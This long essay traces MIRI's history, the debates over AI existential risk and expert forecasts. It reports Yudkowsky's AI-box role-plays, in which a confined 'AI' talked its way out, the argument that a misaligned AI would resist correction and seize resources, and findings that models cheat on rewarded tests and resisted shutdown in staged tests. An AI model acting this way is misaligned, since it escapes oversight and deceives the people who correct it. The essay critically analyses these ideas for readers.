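In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and becomes superhuman through recursive self-improvement. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and that a superhuman mind offered the best chance of preventing this.

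Some of the plan has held up well. Yudkowsky expected the first revenue from AI to come from helping programmers, and programming is now one of its largest markets. Other parts are startling given what he did later. He told readers to prepare to fight any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they lost. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

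Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says its goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings gave the purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders saw no conflict between speed and friendliness, because they thought of friendliness as one more feature to design. In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for the seed AI, and cancelled it two years later.

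### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be moral because it was intelligent. He recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he tried to argue for this formally. If there was a real right and wrong, he thought, a clever enough mind would discover it and act on it. This explains why he could side with the machines against humanity in the 1998 exchange about Vinge.

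By 2001 Yudkowsky had become more cautious. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he described how engineers might design a benevolent machine, but he still treated this as only a precaution.

His view changed completely in 2002, while he was writing a science-fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that the story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought or intention. He compared this imaginary effect with natural selection and human intelligence and saw that all three squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process. An intelligent machine would contain a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a rule for scoring the outcomes. It would steer towards whatever scored highest, and being good at steering would not improve the rule.

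Yudkowsky then reexamined the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, so far as the design made sense, the machine would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

He drew the practical lesson in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from 2008. He had assumed that humanity might destroy itself before the Singularity, but that the Singularity could not go wrong. Now he realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that a project could be careful, well-meaning and better than all its rivals and still fail, because the problem is just as hard however well the rivals are doing. He therefore decided that he was not ready to write code.

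Yudkowsky wrote both accounts six years later, and he admits that he is no longer sure of the order of events. He changed his mind because he had found a mistake in his own reasoning. He had no new evidence about machines, since nobody had built one remotely like the one he feared. Finding the mistake was a good reason to drop the belief that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it did not establish how likely a disaster was.

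### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and his colleagues spent the next twenty years refining the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. A machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine that somebody has switched off reaches none of its goals. Machines with very different aims would therefore all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.
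3. Human values are complicated, so a machine with a slightly wrong version of them may create a world that people would find worthless or could not live in.
4. Machines will become far more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.
5. If the first such machine has the wrong goals, it will be able to stop people from correcting them, so there will be no second attempt.

Nick Bostrom later gave the first two steps their usual names, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Neither requires the machine to be angry or cruel. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that AI might displace civilisation as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need.

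The first step is the easiest to defend, but it establishes very little alone, because it allows for a brilliant machine with either terrible or excellent goals. The case for expecting terrible goals depends on the third step.

In Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine report on the movement, some members illustrate the second step with Gandhi, who would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. The example was meant to reassure, since a machine with good values would likewise refuse to give them up, but a machine with bad values would refuse to have them corrected for the same reason.

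The step also depends on the machine pursuing goals over time. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his reasons was that engineers could build AI as a tool that, like a route planner, works out the best plan and displays it without carrying it out. Engineers can build such tools, but customers also want AI to do the work for them, and AI companies now compete to sell agents that act on their own.

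Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that a confined machine would talk its way out. He played the machine in typed conversations, and a volunteer played the jailer, who only had to keep refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky got out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, but later lost two games played for larger sums of money. He never published the conversations. The experiments suggest that some sensible people would let a machine out, but they are weak evidence about real confinement because the jailers knew that letting him out would hurt nobody.

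### The quarrel with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had removed everything important from the meaning of "Singularity". In *Re* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to a mailing list, he repeated his complaint that people were using the word for the rapid pace of change. According to Maisonneuve, he would stand up at Kurzweil's talks and ask whether the Singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil was selling the idea that progress would continue as it had for a century.

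The magazine's account is not wholly reliable. It names Tyler Emerson as a founder of the institute, though he arrived in 2004 as its executive director. Kurzweil had also proposed several safeguards in his reply to Joy. But he and Yudkowsky did disagree about how much people could change the outcome. If it follows from a curve of technological progress, people can only prepare for it. Yudkowsky thought a small group working on the first machine's goals could decide everyone's fate, which also gave people a strong reason to donate to the institute.

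Despite the quarrel, Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and later joined its board, which gave it publicity it could not have gotten on its own. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations of up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important donor until 2015.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute held seven Singularity Summits, the first at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and the last in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. The organisers invited people who disagreed with them. At Stanford, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shared the programme with Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written a book against engineering human beings. John Horgan, the journalist who finds the movement's beliefs preposterous, spoke in 2008. Vinge spoke at the 2012 summit, as did the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has long argued that people underestimate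 how hard AI is.

More than 800 people came to the 2009 Summit in New York and paid $498 for a weekend ticket, according to *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009). Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, told Maisonneuve's reporter there that he would not hesitate to "annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing", though he hoped some humans would carry on as they were. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who was addressing a rival meeting in a bar seventy blocks away, also expected machine intelligence, but he complained that the movement ignored politics and that many of its members seemed to dislike being human.

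The 2010 Summit was probably the most consequential. Two of its speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were starting an AI company called DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Google bought the company in 2014, and it now builds some of the world's most powerful AI. The Summit's organizers feared a careless race to build AI, but their conference helped one of the leading competitors get started.

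Legg had already told Yudkowsky why he would not wait, in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought the safety problem would take longer to solve than building the first powerful machine, so anyone who solved safety before building would not be the first to build. Another reader answered that there was no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Legg's prediction has held up well so far, since powerful AI has arrived and nobody has solved the safety problem. But if he was right, that is as much a reason for everybody to slow down as for one company to hurry.

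Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute agreed to change its name and to help produce some later Summits. Neither side announced a price. The institute put most of the money from the sale into a fund for a team of researchers on "Friendly AI", its term for AI that reliably has good goals. On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It chose a general name partly because researchers said they would feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded partisan.

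The sale divided the movement's two main activities. Singularity University took over the public event but did not continue it in the same form, and the institute concentrated on research. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, wrote in the newsletter that after twelve years of building a movement it was time to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

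Goertzel was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, though the only project he directed was OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI that the institute had helped to fund. When he blogged about his AI work in the autumn of 2010, the institute's supporters filled the comments with objections. One said that building AGI without complete certainty that it was safe was like committing the Holocaust.

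Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He rejected the stronger claim that anyone who built it without something like a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he assembled one himself from what he had heard people say:

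- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly.
- Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon turn into something else.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will be unable to stop it.
- Unless its designers have proved it friendly, the result will probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

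Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the first one fairly plausible but saw no careful argument for the others. He thought human values were robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He expected gradual progress until a machine was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person, and a sudden takeoff only after that.

His objection is stronger than it may seem, because doubts about several premises compound. Suppose someone accepts the first premise and gives each of the other three a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 34 percent, which is well short of "highly likely" but still a serious risk.

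Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about physics are right, and "safe" has no precise definition. He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their ethics by experiment, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build a machine to guard against the others. He thought that refusing to build AGI would also lead to deaths, and said that people who refused because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma".

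The institute took the complaint seriously. Muehlhauser debated Goertzel in public, and in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) he began by listing points they agreed on, including that humanity was already on a risky course. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm set out the argument in an academic book. They went through well-known moral theories and argued that each would have terrible results if an immensely powerful machine followed it to the letter. A machine told to maximise pleasure, for example, might replace people with the smallest structures that can feel it.

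Muehlhauser and Helm gave a much better defence of the claim that human values are hard to write down, but in their introduction they say only that an AI with different goals "could be disastrous", which Goertzel had never denied. Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel had named him as one of the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, yet in the book Bostrom treats catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. In a reply, Goertzel (2015) disagreed with Bostrom's view that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps let only approved researchers work on it.

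Events have supported Goertzel's doubts about proof. In November 2012, four mathematicians spent a week at the institute working on one part of the problem. A machine that rewrites itself has to rely on its successor's reasoning, but results in logic limit how far any formal system can prove that its own reasoning is sound. The group made progress, and similar work continued for years. But by 2020, the institute's leaders no longer expected such research to succeed in time.

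The AI companies have followed something like Goertzel's experimental path. They have built a series of increasingly capable systems, studied how the systems behave and tried to correct their faults, and none of the early systems has run out of control. But Goertzel wanted humanity to stop once it understood the early systems and choose its next step together, while the companies are making that choice for everyone.

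### Hanson and the single project

Robin Hanson made a different objection in a long debate with Yudkowsky on a blog in November and December 2008. The institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is the sound of something taking off. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps running its AI in a basement, could go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought the whole world economy would speed up together, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest.

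Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the world economy. No sensible investor would believe this. Groups of tools often improve one another for a while, but this usually ends quickly. A company also buys most of what it needs from others, and its best ideas leak or are sold. Hanson thought AI would be similar because he expected intelligence to depend on a huge stock of knowledge and small improvements that no single group could produce alone.

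Yudkowsky replied that no company had ever had tools that redesigned the minds of its engineers. He cited human evolution as evidence that a fairly small change in design can make an enormous difference in power. The human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large, but people have taken over the planet. Hanson answered that people owe this power mostly to culture, which lets them accumulate and share discoveries, and that this again favours large groups over lone projects.

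Neither man could settle the question by pointing to the past, because they disagreed about which parts of it were relevant. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that each side write down exactly how much more intelligence it expects a given investment in intelligence to produce. People could then check which of these curves conflict with history.

Since then, the evidence has mostly favoured Hanson on whether a single project could pull far ahead of the others. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and a large part of everything people have written, and several companies have stayed close together. Yudkowsky was closer to right about design. A general learning method, applied at huge scale, has worked far better than slowly collecting knowledge and special-purpose parts, as Hanson expected developers would need to do.

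If Hanson is right, the future is less alarming, because people would see problems coming and have time to respond. But people could still lose control of the world if a dozen companies advance together and none of them knows how to control what it is building.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

After 2020 the institute gradually gave up on solving the problem in time and turned to warning the public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

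The book updates the third step of the argument for modern AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing a goal into the machine and getting it wrong, but nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and they cannot read those numbers to find out what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are grown rather than built. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain none. A machine could likewise do well in training because of some drive that leads it to do something very different once it has more power.

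Several reviewers took the danger seriously but were not persuaded that it is so certain. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, thought the comparison with evolution was weak, since developers can choose their training methods, test the results and try again. Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, argued that the authors rely on a sudden jump in capability but hardly defend it. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems how to handle stronger ones. The blogger Scott Alexander shared much of the authors' fear but found their story of how a machine might take over needlessly dramatic. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, dismissed the whole prospect.

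Collier identified the most important disagreement. The authors would answer that a machine that can't overpower people is in a different situation from one that can, so good behaviour in the first is little evidence of how the second will behave. This worry is reasonable and would apply even if progress were slow. But it doesn't prove that nothing people learn from weaker systems will carry over, and the claim in the title depends on that.

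Another common complaint is that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes AI products sound powerful. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, replied in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that almost all the people running the leading AI companies had expressed such fears before they had anything to sell. He also could not think of another industry that had tried to attract investors by saying its product might kill everyone.

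### Which premises experiments now support

Experiments support the first step fairly well. With a small amount of further training, researchers have made a capable model give malicious answers on many subjects while it stayed capable. So whatever makes a model capable does not also make it good.

There is also direct evidence that training can miss its target. Models rewarded for passing tests sometimes learn to cheat on them, even though they can explain that nobody wanted them to. That fits the new version of the third step better than the old one. Today's models understand human values in great detail, so a machine is unlikely to cause a disaster simply because it doesn't know what people meant. How reliably a model acts on what it understands remains uncertain.

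The evidence for the second step is more mixed. In staged tests, some models have resisted shutdown or acted against their operators, but researchers disagree about whether this comes from pursuing goals or from imitating stories about AI. In ordinary use, people can stop most models without trouble.

The fourth step is already partly true, though the gains have come over years and only in some kinds of work. No experiment has tested the fifth step, and perhaps none could. Researchers can check whether people are able to correct today's systems, and so far people generally are, but researchers cannot safely run the same check on a machine able to defeat humans.

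Together, these results make the institute's argument much more respectable than it was in 2010, when Goertzel could not find a clear statement of it. They support the claim that a superintelligence might well have the wrong goals, but they do not justify near certainty that everyone would die, because that conclusion depends mainly on the steps with the least evidence.

### The case for a halt

MIRI now says the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody has solved alignment. In 2025 its governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, which no government has adopted, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks advanced chips and bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. That limit is about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4, so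 companies could not legally train another model on GPT-4's scale.

The proposal is a broader form of relinquishment than the narrow bans Kurzweil accepted. It is also a big change for Yudkowsky, who had once planned to move to another country to avoid regulation. As late as 2016 he told Scientific American that he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". Since then, the most advanced AI has come to need huge data centres, which inspectors could find.

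This advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so the institute also wants to restrict research into better methods. That restriction would be much harder to enforce, since a few people with a whiteboard can do some of the research, and it would bring back Joy's problem of how to police knowledge.

Bourgon does not want to give up superintelligence for ever. He told Clearer Thinking that one people could steer would be wonderful, and could bring abundance on a scale otherwise impossible. The institute still has recognisably the same hopes as in 2000, and now disputes only whether anyone is ready to act on them. But its own argument makes it hard to say when anyone would be ready. If good behaviour in a weaker machine is poor evidence about a stronger one, no experiment short of building a superintelligence could fully confirm that somebody had solved alignment.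 Governments would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and the draft's supporters would have to persuade rival powers to keep waiting until they agreed.

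## The 2009 panel of AI researchers and what experts have said since

The arguments for MIRI's proposed halt concern machines that nobody has built, so a government considering the halt would want to know whether the people who build AI believe those arguments. Their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), studied such fears in 2008 and 2009 and was mostly unconvinced.

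### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel while he was president of AAAI. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technology enthusiasts were getting louder and other people were very worried about intelligent machines. AAAI asked the panel to respond to the fear that people might lose control of computers, and cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity.

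The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Other members included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team that won a desert race for driverless cars, and Andrew Ng, who was starting to train neural networks on graphics chips. Neither Vinge, Kurzweil nor anyone from the Singularity Institute was a member. After months of email and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

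Horvitz chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of splicing genes. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two meetings shared only a sense of social responsibility. The biologists had urgent decisions to make and had already halted some experiments, while the AI researchers saw no emergency.

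The panel split into three groups. The first studied the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, the second shorter-term problems, and the third ethics and law. AAAI had originally asked the second group to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the chairs' report contains no dates or probabilities.

### What the panel concluded

The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. According to the New York Times, the researchers also doubted that intelligence could arise spontaneously from the internet, which was one of Vinge's four routes.

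They said very little about why. The closest the report comes to giving a reason is noting that AI had made "relatively graceful" progress and that researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. The panel wanted to tell the public why scientists felt comfortable, but the chairs' interim report did not set out the reasons, and AAAI's page on the panel links to no final report. Slow progress in the past is fair evidence about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do AI research themselves, which was Good's point.

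The panelists also disagreed on some points, which is easy to miss in the word "overall". David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines will inevitably design smarter versions of themselves and that this would be "incredibly dangerous". He thought nobody could predict when. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, once told him it would take between five and five hundred years, and McAllester liked to repeat that answer.

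The members took near-term harms more seriously. They worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of nobody who had tried this yet. The New York Times reported that the researchers also asked what a criminal could do with a speech program that sounded like a real person. Criminals now use cloned voices to steal money. The newspaper also reported that the researchers expected AI to destroy a widening range of jobs, though the chairs' report does not mention job losses.

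Despite their doubts, Horvitz and Selman recommended research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some panel members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so researchers could estimate how likely each version of it was. For the nearer term, the panel asked for work on privacy and computer security, machines that could explain their reasoning, and smoother ways to pass control between machines and people.

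Horvitz and Selman reprinted their findings in a book about the Singularity as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), and Vinge added a short reply. He thought, as he had in 1993, that the most important safeguard was better tools for people and machines to work together. He also thought nobody needed to be a lone voice calling attention to the Singularity, since more and more people would work on it, "mostly for happy reasons".

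### Changes of mind

The co-chairs still considered the question open. In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects, with a new report every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control among the topics, though Horvitz still expected delays in deploying useful AI to do more harm than AI itself. He wrote that people's anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and worried that they might shut down valuable research. That worry is reasonable, but it also means that the field had an interest in reassuring people.

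In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped", and noted that they had come from outside the field. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of research. Neural networks made this possible once they had several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Their central ideas dated from the 1980s, but many researchers had given up on them, and Selman admitted that the field had not seen the advance coming.

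The panel took comfort mainly from the field's disappointing past, which its members expected to continue. The pace changed within about three years, which counts against that reasoning. Selman still listed common sense as an unsolved problem. In his example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader has to work out whether "it" is the ball or the table. Today's models answer such questions easily.

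Some experts had always been worried. Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. By 2015 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was writing that unconstrained success in AI "brings huge risks and huge benefits". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, had said that future AIs would not be under human control. People who feared AI collected such statements to refute journalists who claimed that no real expert agreed with them, and the statements did refute that claim. But there were eminent sceptics too, including Ng, who said in 2015 that he did not worry about evil machines for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

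The best-known changes of mind came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He had thought machines smarter than people were at least thirty to fifty years away, but he no longer did, partly because many copies of a digital system can pool what each learns. Bengio became an equally prominent campaigner for safety. In the same month that Hinton left Google, he, Bengio and Horvitz signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun continued to dismiss the idea. All three prizewinners understand neural networks about as well as anyone alive, so that understanding alone cannot settle the question.

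### Surveys from 2006 to 2023

Lists of names cannot show how common an opinion is, so researchers have also run surveys. An early one, in 2006, was about losing control of automated systems in general. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* presented internet experts with a scenario for 2020 in which automated systems would cut people out of activities such as security and surveillance so completely that nobody would notice the dangers until they were impossible to reverse. Of 742 respondents, 42 percent agreed and 54 percent disagreed.

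Engineers and computer scientists were prominent among those who disagreed, while many sociologists and government workers took the scenario seriously. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, could have answered either way. She thought people always have control but often give it up, as when an airline agent says the computer won't allow something. The scenario combined several claims in one sentence, so the totals don't show which ones people rejected. Many of those who disagreed objected only to the words "impossible to reverse".

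In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to answer a survey that asked directly about human-level AI, and 170 replied. The median estimates were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. On average, respondents gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly for humanity. However, some of them came from conferences on AGI, whose attendees already take the idea seriously.

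Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Their three surveys are no longer current, but they are still the largest of their kind.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
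| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the last two columns were 69 years apart in 2023, though they should be nearly the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace's team also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a set number of years. Those asked for a year gave earlier dates.

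Wording affected the answers about danger as well. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was 10 percent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. This suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and made one up on the spot.

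The low response rate is another problem. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of those who answered in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If everyone who ignored the survey put the chance below 10 percent, the true share would be 6 to 8 percent. This assumption is extreme, but even that share would be a sizeable minority of published AI researchers. The surveys therefore show that serious concern is common enough in the field to be respectable, but not how large the danger is or even what the typical researcher believes about it.

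### The forecasting panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better way to measure expert opinion because it questions the same people repeatedly. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with a group of "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and had to explain their reasoning.

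The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

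The median date of 2050 leaves out the one in five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Once that chance is included, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Assuming that AGI does come by 2100, the experts put a 25 percent chance on its arriving by 2039 and a 25 percent chance on its arriving after 2065. A government that planned only for 2050 would therefore run a substantial risk of having much less time than it expected.

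The question is about what the panel will agree on, and overlooking this has already led to a mistake. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can be very different. If everyone is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose a scenario, the average answer is 25 percent, even if nobody thinks a majority could choose it. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* and its report.

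The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an example of level 8 and the rise of human beings is level 10. On average, the experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance. This question is about as close as a survey has come to asking about the Singularity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

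*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average forecast can move just because different people answered. It follows named forecasters instead, and their dates do not move steadily in one direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

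### Skill at building and skill at forecasting

People who are very good at building AI can be bad at predicting it, as the 2009 panel was. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions, but mostly on questions about world politics that could be checked within months or a few years, and many of them have no technical knowledge of AI.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, 169 people in all. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

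Both groups had underestimated AI. The specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction rests partly on underestimating the technology. But a forecaster who is right about the speed of progress can still be wrong about whether powerful machines will turn on people, and nobody has a track record on that question.

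### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Some of the highest expectations come from people who work at AI companies. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

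A detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains how the company ran the surveys. The public sample was 10,980 members of an online panel, so it leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Between 12 and 21 percent answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those answers. Counting them lowers the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent, which widens the gap with the staff. The 1,334 staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so the two groups' figures are not strictly comparable. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting such a discovery had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

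The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else and use them every day, which is a good reason to take their expectations seriously. But they also chose to work at a company whose founders expected rapid progress, and many will become richer if it happens. The survey cannot separate what they know from what they already believed or hoped for. It also included no question about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

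The American public expects less from AI than experts do, and likes it less. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. These figures had barely changed from 50 and 10 percent the year before. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a wider gap on jobs, where 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public were positive.

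Public concern is therefore poor evidence that people accept the arguments of Yudkowsky or of Good in his later years. Someone who doubts that AI will make a great discovery by 2030 can still dislike AI for taking jobs or spreading lies.

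## How Singularity University presents the promise and danger of AI

Peter Diamandis thinks the public is wrong to be gloomy about the future. When he interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, for his podcast in January 2026, he cited a Pew survey in which 45 percent of Americans said they would rather live in the past and only 14 percent in the future (The Singju Post, 2026). He called this "insane" and said that those who preferred the past had obviously never read history. Diamandis has spent years trying to make people more optimistic, and his best-known effort is Singularity University, which he and Kurzweil founded in 2009.

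### From summer school to conference business

Kurzweil announced Singularity University in a TED talk, and it began as a nonprofit on a campus it leased from NASA. It has never been accredited and grants no degrees. Google, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech were among its early sponsors. Its main offering was a ten-week summer programme in which students took on "grand challenges", such as hunger or dirty water, and looked for ideas that could help a billion people. In the first year, 1,200 people applied for 40 places. By 2012 the programme cost $25,000 and had 2,400 applicants for 80 places, according to Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012).

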